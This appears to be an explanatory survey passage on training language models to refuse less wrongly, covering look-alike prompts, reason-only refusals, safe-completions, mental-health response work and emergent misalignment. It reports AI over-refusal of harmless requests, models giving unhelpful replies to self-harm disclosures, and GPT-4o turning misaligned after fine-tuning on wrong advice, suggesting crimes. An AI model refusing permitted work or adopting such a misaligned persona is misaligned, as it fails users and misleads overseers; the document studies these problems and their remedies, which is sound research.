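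The same kind of data also helped a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose wrong refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%. But its over-refusal rate on XSTest did not improve, and neither did Qwen3-8B's in the matching experiment. The pairs about politics apparently taught the models which political requests to refuse, but very little about requests on other topics, such as killing weeds.

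Adding more general harmless data reduced over-refusal outside politics. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B after 12 passes through the training data. Results for the trained models are averages over two runs. "Unsafe elsewhere" is the average unsafe-response rate on three general safety tests.

| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Harmless half of pairs refused | XSTest over-refusal | Unsafe elsewhere |
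|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | not given | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general prompts | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, general prompts and boundary examples | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the refusals-only models used a more complete set of refusals, and the general prompts had the model's own answers in one row and imported answers in the other. Even so, the last column shows that most of the safety that refusals about politics seemed to provide on every subject disappeared once the model also learned to answer harmless questions. The final row is a good result for a developer who only wanted a rule about political manipulation, but anyone who had counted on the 0.2% would need refusals on the other subjects too.

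### Whose answers to use

The helpful answers in these mixes can come from the model itself or from a stronger one. López-Ávila and colleagues compared answers from an outside dataset with Qwen3-8B's own answers to almost exactly the same prompts. The over-refusal rate on XSTest was 15.20% after training on the outside answers and 5.20% after training on the model's own. With a second version of the refusal data, the rates were 25.20% and 4.40%. Unsafe answers increased modestly when the model was trained on its own answers.

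Part of the benefit may come from checking the answers, because a classifier had checked that the model's own answers weren't refusals, but nobody had checked the imported ones. Changing only the random seed also moved the XSTest rate by up to eight points at some stages of training, so the 21-point difference is more convincing than the 10-point one.

The researchers also used a different loss for harmless examples, which affects how far the result applies to ordinary SFT. For each position in a harmless answer, they minimised

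$$\sum_{v} \pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the forward KL divergence, is zero when the new model makes the same predictions as the original. Unlike in ordinary SFT, the target for each token is whatever probability the original model gave it, so the examples hold the model's existing behaviour in place while the refusals change it elsewhere. That suits a model like Qwen3-8B, which refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts to begin with. It would be a poor way to correct a model that already refuses too much, because the loss would preserve the refusals as well.

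López-Ávila and colleagues also built FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 harmless prompts that sound alarming. It covers 18 kinds of false alarm, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games and "liquidate assets" in one about venture capital. A classifier removed the prompts it labeled harmful, then those that Qwen3-8B hadn't answered. Adding the rest to the refusals in the training data sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The effect on safety is unclear, because the paper's text reports fewer unsafe answers than with refusals alone, while a figure caption reports more.

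Ten of FakeHarm's 18 kinds match XSTest's ten categories, so the better XSTest score partly reflects training on the same kinds of question. Overlap between training data and tests is common in this research. Lu and colleagues trained on XSTest's prompts directly, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes an RL method that takes 10% of its harmless prompts from OR-Bench. A developer who uses any of these datasets needs a test that doesn't overlap with it to find out whether over-refusal has fallen.

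### Prevention and cure

These experiments mostly show that adding harmless look-alikes limits the over-refusal caused by training on new refusals. A developer whose finished model already refuses too much has a slightly different problem, and there is less evidence that look-alikes solve it. Even with the matched examples, both of Xue and colleagues' models refused more than they had before safety training. Training with the political pairs also left refusals higher than before, as measured by XSTest.

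Gupta, Shah and Zhang found the same with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already a chat model when they trained it on difficult harmful prompts. They also measured how often it refused harmless requests that had no role-play or other elaborate framing. Training on the hardest refusals raised the rate from 4.5% to 32.0%. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts reduced it to 14.3%, still about three times the original rate. A model trained for the same time on ordinary prompts refused 4.7%, so the refusals caused the increase, not fine-tuning in general.

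In one partial exception, Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on matched examples and on refusals that followed a short compliant opening. Its refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts fell from 56% to 39%, but its refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 4.9% to 55.3%. A developer who still has the earlier version of a model and its training data could retrain from there with look-alikes in the mix, which is closer to what researchers have shown to work than adding look-alikes at the end.

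### When look-alikes hardly help

Lu and colleagues also tried just adding XSTest's safe prompts to the training mix. Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest fell only from 21% to 16%, even though the model had trained on those same prompts, and its rate on OR-Bench didn't change. Xue and colleagues seemed to get much better results with almost the same number of matched examples. One likely reason is that XSTest's prompts weren't written to resemble the particular refusals in Lu and colleagues' mix. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including their refusals, models and training settings.

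Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal by how much training on one prompt changes the model's response to another. For a small training step on prompt $x$ with response $y$, the change in the model's predictions for a different prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $G$ is the usual SFT gradient on the token scores, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The important term, $K$, measures how much the model's scores for the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If $K$ is large, training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

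As an invented example, suppose a harmful prompt and its look-alike have a similarity of 0.8, where a prompt's similarity to itself is 1. A training step that raises the score of "Sorry" by 1 on the harmful prompt would then raise it by roughly 0.8 on the look-alike. It would raise it by only about 0.1 on a question about hurricanes whose similarity to the harmful prompt is 0.1.

The researchers measured the similarity between 25 harmful, 25 look-alike and 25 ordinary prompts, using only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were very similar, and SFT hardly changed this. They therefore think refusals will keep spreading to look-alikes unless something first separates the two groups inside the model.

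Their method, contrastive refinement, does this in an extra stage before ordinary SFT with refusals. It uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, without responses except in a small loss term that protects general ability. At a middle layer, the loss pulls the activations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, giving more weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay fixed.

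| Training | Llama 3 8B: XSTest over-refusal | Llama 3 8B: OR-Bench over-refusal | Llama 3 8B: unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: OR-Bench over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with refusals | 21% | 41% | 7% | 34% | 66% | 5% |
| Look-alikes added to SFT | 16% | 41% | 9% | 26% | 47% | 5% |
| Contrastive refinement, then SFT | 7% | 15% | 9% | 7% | 29% | 6% |

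The OR-Bench columns are the fairer test because the look-alikes came from XSTest. Contrastive refinement did clearly better on OR-Bench for both models, with almost no loss of safety. But Llama 3's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated its general answers above those of the ordinary SFT model only 46% of the time. The extra stage also requires access to the model's internal layers, so developers who fine-tune through a company's platform can't normally use it.

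### FalseReject

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, changed the answers as well as the prompts. Their dataset has about 16,000 look-alikes in 44 categories of harm. To make them varied, a language model first picks out the people, places, objects and ideas in existing harmful prompts and records how they are connected. A second model uses these connections to write a prompt that looks harmful but isn't, and a third judges whether the prompt is safe. The pipeline keeps a prompt only if at least one model from a pool refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. If a prompt fails, the second model tries again using the criticism.

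Each training answer starts with a statement that the request could have a safe or an unsafe meaning, followed by a detailed response to the safe one, an explanation of what would be worrying about the unsafe one, and a short summary with a caution. This format is meant to teach the model to distinguish the two meanings instead of answering every alarming prompt.

The researchers trained several base models on 12,000 examples from Tülu 3's data, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For Llama 3 8B, adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of FalseReject's test prompts that got a useful answer from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which came from other researchers, the share rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. Scores on four sets of harmful prompts stayed level or improved slightly.

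Harmless look-alikes can also make models more cautious. This happened with models trained on reasoning problems, which had very little safety training. Only 17.1% of Llama 3 8B's responses to AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, were safe. Adding FalseReject examples with written-out reasoning raised this to 100%, although all the prompts in those examples were harmless. The model evidently learned some caution from the parts of the answers that discuss unsafe readings of the prompts.

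The scoring may inflate these figures. Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer that avoids harmful content as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that answered every prompt this way would score 100% on both, though some users would still find it evasive. Training on the four-part format teaches models to give answers close to these. The experiment also can't show how much the new prompts and the new style of answer each contributed, because they were always used together.

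### Removing the apology

A typical refusal in a training set starts with a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* tests what each part teaches a model. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models, with no earlier chat training, on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from the dataset that Bianchi and colleagues released. A larger Llama model rewrote the 256 safety responses in several ways, keeping the prompts unchanged and as much of the wording as possible.

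In the versions with no apology, the response only explains what is wrong with the request. For a prompt about counterfeit money, a generic reason begins with the claim that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while a request-specific reason is that counterfeiting money is illegal. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. OKTest is another set of harmless look-alikes, and MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

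| Safety responses in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench complied with | MaliciousInstruct complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then apology | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Apology only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, generic | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, request-specific | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

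Replacing the usual refusals with request-specific reasons raised the share of XSTest's prompts that the model answered from 39% to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by two or three points. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on apologies and reasons said it could not help with anything that might cause damage. The model trained only on reasons gave instructions, and it still explained why blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous.

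The pattern was the same in all four model families, and in Llama 3.1 70B the rate on XSTest rose from 50% to 75% when the apology was left out. On four other sets of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, the 8-billion-parameter model complied 20% of the time after training on the reason alone and 21% after training on both the apology and the reason. Refusal of harmful requests weakened somewhat more in Mistral 7B, which complied with 8% of MaliciousInstruct after training on request-specific reasons, up from 0% with ordinary refusals.

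Response length doesn't explain the improvement. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, about as long as a stock apology, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of XSTest's prompts. The number of refusals also mattered less without the apology. Increasing the safety examples from 256 to 2,048 reduced the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered from 48% to 16% when the refusals contained only apologies, but only from 71% to 70% when they contained only reasons.

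### Why a fixed opening matters

Apologies at the start of refusals are almost identical, so a model can learn to produce them without using much of the prompt. Kim and Kim tested which words their models relied on by blanking out one word of a prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about its first response token changed. In a manual check of 79 XSTest prompts, the model trained on refusals that gave only reasons relied mainly on meaningful words in 78. The model trained on apologies and reasons did so in 7, and relied mainly on risky-looking words in 48.

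The apology's meaning is only part of the problem. In another version, every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, yet the model answered only 44% of XSTest's prompts. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a professional. The phrase seems to have become a marker for safety responses, and the model used it whenever a prompt resembled those in the safety data. Replacing the single apology with 15 different ones raised the rate to only 55%, compared with 71% without any apology.

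In a further test, each version kept the apology only in responses to prompts containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". These made up about 51 of the 256 responses. When the word was "shoot", the model's rate of answering harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while the rate stayed at 88% or above in the other versions. The result for "money" is less convincing. The rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all the versions that attached the apology to other words. With only 50 test prompts per word, that six-point difference is three prompts.

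These results fit the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training changes the first few tokens of a response most. If the decision to refuse depends on one familiar opening, a few alarming words in the request may be enough to trigger it. Without a standard opening, the model has to begin with something about the request itself, which for a harmless request is usually the start of an answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments support it only indirectly.

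### Choosing between the remedies

Adding look-alikes and removing apologies both weaken the link between alarming words and refusal, so their benefits may overlap. We can't rank them from the published scores because the papers measured refusal differently. Kim and Kim used a strict judge model that counted evasive answers as refusals, while Xue and colleagues and Lu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases. The same reason-only model answered 81% of XSTest's prompts under a looser standard and 71% under the strict one.

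None of these studies combined matched look-alikes with reason-only refusals and compared the result with each remedy alone. The reason-only experiments had no look-alikes in the training mix, and the experiments with matched examples and boundary pairs kept ordinary refusals. FalseReject comes closest, but its reasoned answers are for harmless prompts, and it never tests those prompts with plain answers. A proper test would train four models on the same harmful prompts, two with ordinary refusals and two with reason-only refusals, and add matched look-alikes for one model of each kind. It would need a judge model, because a search for refusal phrases would count "It is highly illegal and dangerous" as compliance.

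Combining the remedies might also make a model less safe than either would alone. Each usually lowered safety by a few points, and if those losses add up, a developer with a strict policy might not accept the result. The losses might equally overlap, like the benefits.

For a developer who is training from a base model and controls the refusal data, rewriting the refusals is probably the easier change to try first, because it needs no new prompts and a language model can do the rewriting. There is much less evidence that it works on a finished chat model that has already learned to apologise, since all the fine-tuning in *Refuse without Refusal* began from base models. Adding look-alikes has at least limited new over-refusal in chat models, and it is the better choice when the wrong refusals concentrate on one subject and the developer can write pairs for it.

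Removing the apology has a drawback for users as well. A response that only explains why something is dangerous may leave unclear whether the model will help, and some people will ask again. Putting the apology after the reason is a reasonable compromise because users still get a clear refusal. With this order, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60% of XSTest's prompts, compared with 39% when the apology came first.

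## Sensitive domains: partial and supportive answers in place of refusals

Harmless look-alikes and reworded refusals are meant for requests that a model should either answer or decline, but some requests don't fit either option. If someone tells a chat model that they have been thinking about suicide, a refusal leaves them with no support and no helpline number, and doing whatever they ask next could be worse. Ordinary refusal examples won't teach a model to write a good reply, which takes the person seriously, leaves out anything that would make self-harm easier, and encourages them to contact people who can help.

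Medicine raises a similar difficulty. Someone determined to take an illegal drug may be safer knowing some facts about it, but the same facts could encourage heavier use. Anthropic says the line between reducing harm and enabling it is difficult to draw. In the system prompt for Claude Fable 5, the company tells the model to withhold doses, timing and drug combinations but still give information that could save a life in the moment.

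In dual-use science, the danger often depends on the amount of detail. Biology textbooks explain how viruses spread, but a working protocol for altering a virus could help someone make a weapon. If a model can only answer fully or refuse, its developer has to turn away students or risk helping an attacker.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Teaching a model safety mainly through refusals can make its response depend on how a request is worded instead of how dangerous the answer would be. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was taught this way. Two prompts asked it for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, so the answer would have been equally dangerous both times. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

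*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted instead for GPT-5. It trains the model to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, whatever the user's intent appears to be.

OpenAI also changed the policy on illegal activity. Under the old rules, the model refused any prompt that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known ones. It should still decline to give even general information to someone who states an extreme intent, such as wanting to blow up a building.

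Training starts with SFT. The researchers give a reasoning model each prompt together with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model that can see the policy filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on what remains, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in front of it. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o3. At that time the instruction was to comply or refuse, and the new one allows three kinds of response:

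- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and suggests alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

In one published training example, the user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds in their bag. The target response declines, explains that this is illegal and can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It gives a reason, as the reason-only refusals discussed earlier do, but it still opens by declining.

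RL follows. For each response $i$ that the model samples, one reward model scores safety, $s_i$, and another scores helpfulness, $h_i$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for example with a clear explanation and a safer alternative. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no credit, however helpful it is.

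Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1.0. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. A reward based only on whether the model correctly complied or refused would not favour the overview.

However, multiplying the two scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit. A fourth response that scored 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would get a reward of 0.7, so a mild violation would beat the fully safe overview. Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

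### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether they were trained with refusal training or safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts on safety-related subjects from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each response as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

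| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The increase in safety on dual-use prompts is the most important result, since the method was designed for them. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive, because it follows partly from the rating scale. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition, a response that teaches the user about safety scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain a point or two, even though a user with malicious intent might not find its responses much more helpful.

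Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. These reviewers used their own judgement and didn't see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with the rest tied. The results for GPT-5 and o3 were similar.

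When the new models did give unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. However, it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation.

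### How much of this comes from SFT

The controlled comparison changed the SFT targets and the RL reward together, and Yuan and colleagues report no results for a model with only the new SFT data. They describe safe-completions as mainly a change to RL, with SFT setting up the initial behaviour. A developer who only has access to SFT therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement to expect.

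The SFT and RL stages may both matter. RL can only reward responses that the model samples, and a model that had learned only to comply or refuse might rarely write a careful partial answer. SFT makes such answers common enough for RL to strengthen. SFT can also teach this style of response on its own, as the FalseReject experiments showed.

SFT is less suited to teaching how serious different mistakes are. The judge model removes unsafe answers from the SFT data, so the data doesn't show the model that a vague hint is a smaller error than a full recipe. The RL reward does distinguish between the two. The reduction in severity is therefore probably due more to RL, but nobody has published the experiment that would settle this.

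A developer can copy the SFT procedure with fairly little effort. The procedure requires a written policy, a model good enough to apply it and a judge, but no human-written answers. Writing the policy is likely to be the hard part, especially for mental health, where the quality of a reply depends on much more than what it withholds.

### Defining a good response to distress

A model can fail a distressed person without revealing anything dangerous. Suppose a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A sympathetic reply that treats the belief as true would pass most tests for harmful content, but it could strengthen the delusion.

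OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an attempt to correct such failures in GPT-5. The company first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what these conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. They cover three areas:

- **Psychosis and mania.** The guide also includes milder signs, such as an isolated delusion. The model should respond with empathy but not affirm beliefs that have no basis in reality.
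- **Suicide and self-harm.** The signs may be explicit, such as a stated plan, or indirect. The model should respond safely and direct the person to professional help such as a crisis line.
- **Emotional reliance on AI.** This means an attachment to the model that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Ordinary friendly use doesn't count, and the model should support the user's ties with other people.

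In OpenAI's example for the aircraft case, the model acknowledges the user's fear, then says plainly that nothing outside the user can steal or insert their thoughts. It offers exercises for calming panic, suggests contacting a professional or a trusted friend, gives a crisis number, and asks which part is most frightening. When another user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model thanks them, says it can't replace other people, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

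More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which is the work closest to producing SFT data. Others analysed the model's responses, rated responses from different models for safety, or advised on the general approach.

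### The reported 65% to 80% fall

To evaluate the updated model, OpenAI estimated how often responses in real traffic fell short of the guides, had clinicians rate about 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two evaluations compared it with the August 2025 GPT-5 model.

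| Area | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved, so the change is probably real, but its size is much less certain. For psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%, more than twice the reduction clinicians saw. The different baselines may account for some of the gap.

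The automated tests also favour the new model in two ways. First, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so a low score for the August model partly reflects how the cases were chosen. Second, OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may have learned any mistakes in the guides and then scored well for them.

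The clinicians' ratings are the best check on this, but their verdicts on whether a response was desirable matched 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who each rejected half of the responses at random. If one clinician writes an SFT target that another would have marked undesirable, the model learns the first clinician's opinion. Developers could have several clinicians review each target and keep only the targets they agree on, though this might remove the hardest cases from the data.

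The real-traffic figures have a different weakness because the relevant conversations are very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. At a rate of 0.01%, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in its measurement methods can have a large effect on the figures.

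It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training data. OpenAI did not publish the number of examples, the share that clinicians wrote, the proportions in the training mix, or how it divided the work between SFT and RL. Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the 65% reduction to both the improved model and additional safeguards.

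Side effects seem to have been small where OpenAI measured them. Most other safety scores in the addendum rose, though the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI did not report an over-refusal rate for the update. A developer copying this approach would need to test for the equivalent error, which here would be suggesting a crisis line to someone who is just having a bad week.

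### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Some messages look dangerous only in light of earlier ones. A request for help writing an affectionate letter to a sister is ordinary on its own, and the model should help. But if the user said an hour earlier that they had given away their possessions and wouldn't be around much longer, the model should stop and ask about that.

Single-turn SFT examples can't teach this difference. In the SFT loss, the target depends on the prompt $x$, and if $x$ contains only the request for a letter, there can be only one right answer. Training on a cautious reply would make the model cautious with everyone who asks for help writing to their sister. The example needs to include the earlier messages, preferably alongside a second conversation that ends with the same request but has an innocent history. The two conversations would form a boundary pair, with the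 distinguishing evidence in the earlier messages.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports an update to how the model handles conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company worked with mental health experts to change its policies and training so that the model would notice warning signs that emerge gradually. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

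Warning signs may also be spread over separate conversations, which the model normally can't see together, so OpenAI trained another model to write safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries. Better training data could not have replaced this feature, because a model can't respond to information that isn't in its context.

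These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI published neither the starting rates nor the final ones. An increase from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% would both be improvements of 50%. The summaries can also contain errors. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which is a little worrying because they may change how the model treats someone in a later conversation.

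Independent tests have found similar recent progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

### Claude Fable 5 and the system prompt

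Claude Fable 5's developer turned first to the system prompt to correct the model's poor handling of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Anthropic considered the model's score of 58% without a system prompt a step back from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored 70%. The margins of error are about 14 points on each score, so the numbers alone don't establish a decline. The company's policy experts also read the conversations, tested the same underlying model without Fable's extra safeguards, and found four recurring faults:

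- It suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge.
- It introduced diagnoses that the user hadn't mentioned, such as depression.
- It agreed with users' reasons for avoiding professional help.
- It described self-harm as an effective way of coping.

The first two had become more common, while the others occurred at about the same rates as in the earlier model. Adding refusals to the training data would not have corrected any of them, because the model was right to respond in each case but its responses were unhelpful.

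Anthropic added instructions about all four faults to the system prompt before release. The substitutes and diagnoses became less frequent, and agreement about avoiding help declined somewhat. The instructions were less effective at reducing descriptions of self-harm as effective coping, and Anthropic said it would consider correcting that through training. They also raised refusals of harmless questions on the subject from zero to 0.45%.

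The table shows how much training has improved in later models. It gives the share of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | Release | No system prompt | With claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

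Fable 5.1 did no better overall than Fable 5 without a system prompt, within the precision of this test. But Anthropic found that the newer model was less likely to suggest substitutes and more likely to ask directly whether the user was having suicidal thoughts. It still tended to imply that self-harm can bring relief, so Anthropic again added an instruction to the system prompt, which only partly worked. Anthropic had also noted that Opus 5's answers were often too long for someone in crisis, and used the system prompt to ask for shorter ones. Anthropic described the mental health results of Opus 5.5, released in late September, as comparable to those of Opus 5.

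A developer can make this kind of correction in the system prompt in a day and remove it if it causes trouble. The system prompt also suits facts that go out of date. Anthropic uses it to direct people to a working eating disorder helpline, because without that instruction the model may still recommend one that has closed. A helpline number learned from SFT examples would stay in the model until someone retrained it.

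However, the correction protects only people who use the model with that prompt. Developers who build their own products on the API start without it, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add something similar. The SFT procedure for safe-completions suggests a way to train such a correction into the model. The model's developer could generate answers with the successful system prompt, check them, and then train the model on the same conversations without the prompt. This should work best for faults that the prompt reliably corrects. For the claim that self-harm is effective coping, many generated answers would still include the claim, so clinicians would probably need to write or edit the target answers.

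### When the advice in the training data is wrong

Replacing refusals with real answers puts advice into the training data, and mistakes in that advice can affect the model's behavior well beyond the subject it covers. Researchers had already seen this kind of spread, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) tested whether training on wrong advice also causes it.

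The researchers used language models to write datasets in which an assistant gives incorrect information about one narrow subject, such as car maintenance or law. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset, asked the resulting models a set of open-ended questions, and used a second model to judge the share of misaligned answers. In one question, a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o first suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the version trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

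Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of many subjects caused this misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. So neither the choice of subject nor fine-tuning in general was the cause. This is reassuring for developers who want to add accurate medical or legal answers, although even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The problem also occurs outside SFT. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when the researchers used RL to reward wrong answers, and the effect was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

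To find out why, the researchers examined GPT-4o's internal features with a sparse autoencoder. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers. Weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal information.

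This is consistent with how SFT lowers the loss. A model can lower its loss by learning each false statement separately, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice, which makes all the false statements more likely at once. The second change also affects the model's behavior wherever that character would act differently from a helpful assistant.

To reverse the damage, OpenAI fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on secure code. After 30 training steps, which used 120 examples, none of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. The researchers say that correct data on unrelated subjects can also work, though the 120-example result is for secure code. Needing so few examples is encouraging, but a score of zero on a fixed set of questions doesn't prove that the model is back to where it started.

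Correct examples may also work better after the bad ones than mixed in with them. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, mixing in an equal number of ordinary conversations did not stop risky financial advice from causing misalignment. This is only weak evidence, because the two experiments used different models and the ordinary conversations didn't correct the bad advice. Still, a developer who finds wrong answers in a medical dataset shouldn't rely on the correct ones to offset them.

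The same finding is a reason not to train a model to give deliberately wrong answers to dual-use questions. Such answers would look complete but contain errors, so that anyone who followed them would fail. OpenAI didn't test this exact case, but the data would closely resemble the data that made GPT-4o misaligned. Leaving out the dangerous details, and telling the user so, avoids that risk.

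## Generic or inconsistent persona: demonstrations of style and character

In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on wrong answers changed GPT-4o's character as well as its advice. Developers who add style demonstrations also want to change a model's character, but in a way they choose. They often say the model has a weak persona, which can mean any of three complaints.

The voice may be so bland that any assistant could have written the reply. It may change between prompts, as with the quiz companion that was sarcastic about Paris but not about the Moon. Or it may be strong in the first few replies of a conversation and gone by the fortieth. The usual style demonstration, one prompt with one reply in the right voice, remedies blandness. But because it contains only one exchange, it can't show a model how to use the same voice for differently worded prompts or keep it through a long conversation.

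### Measuring character

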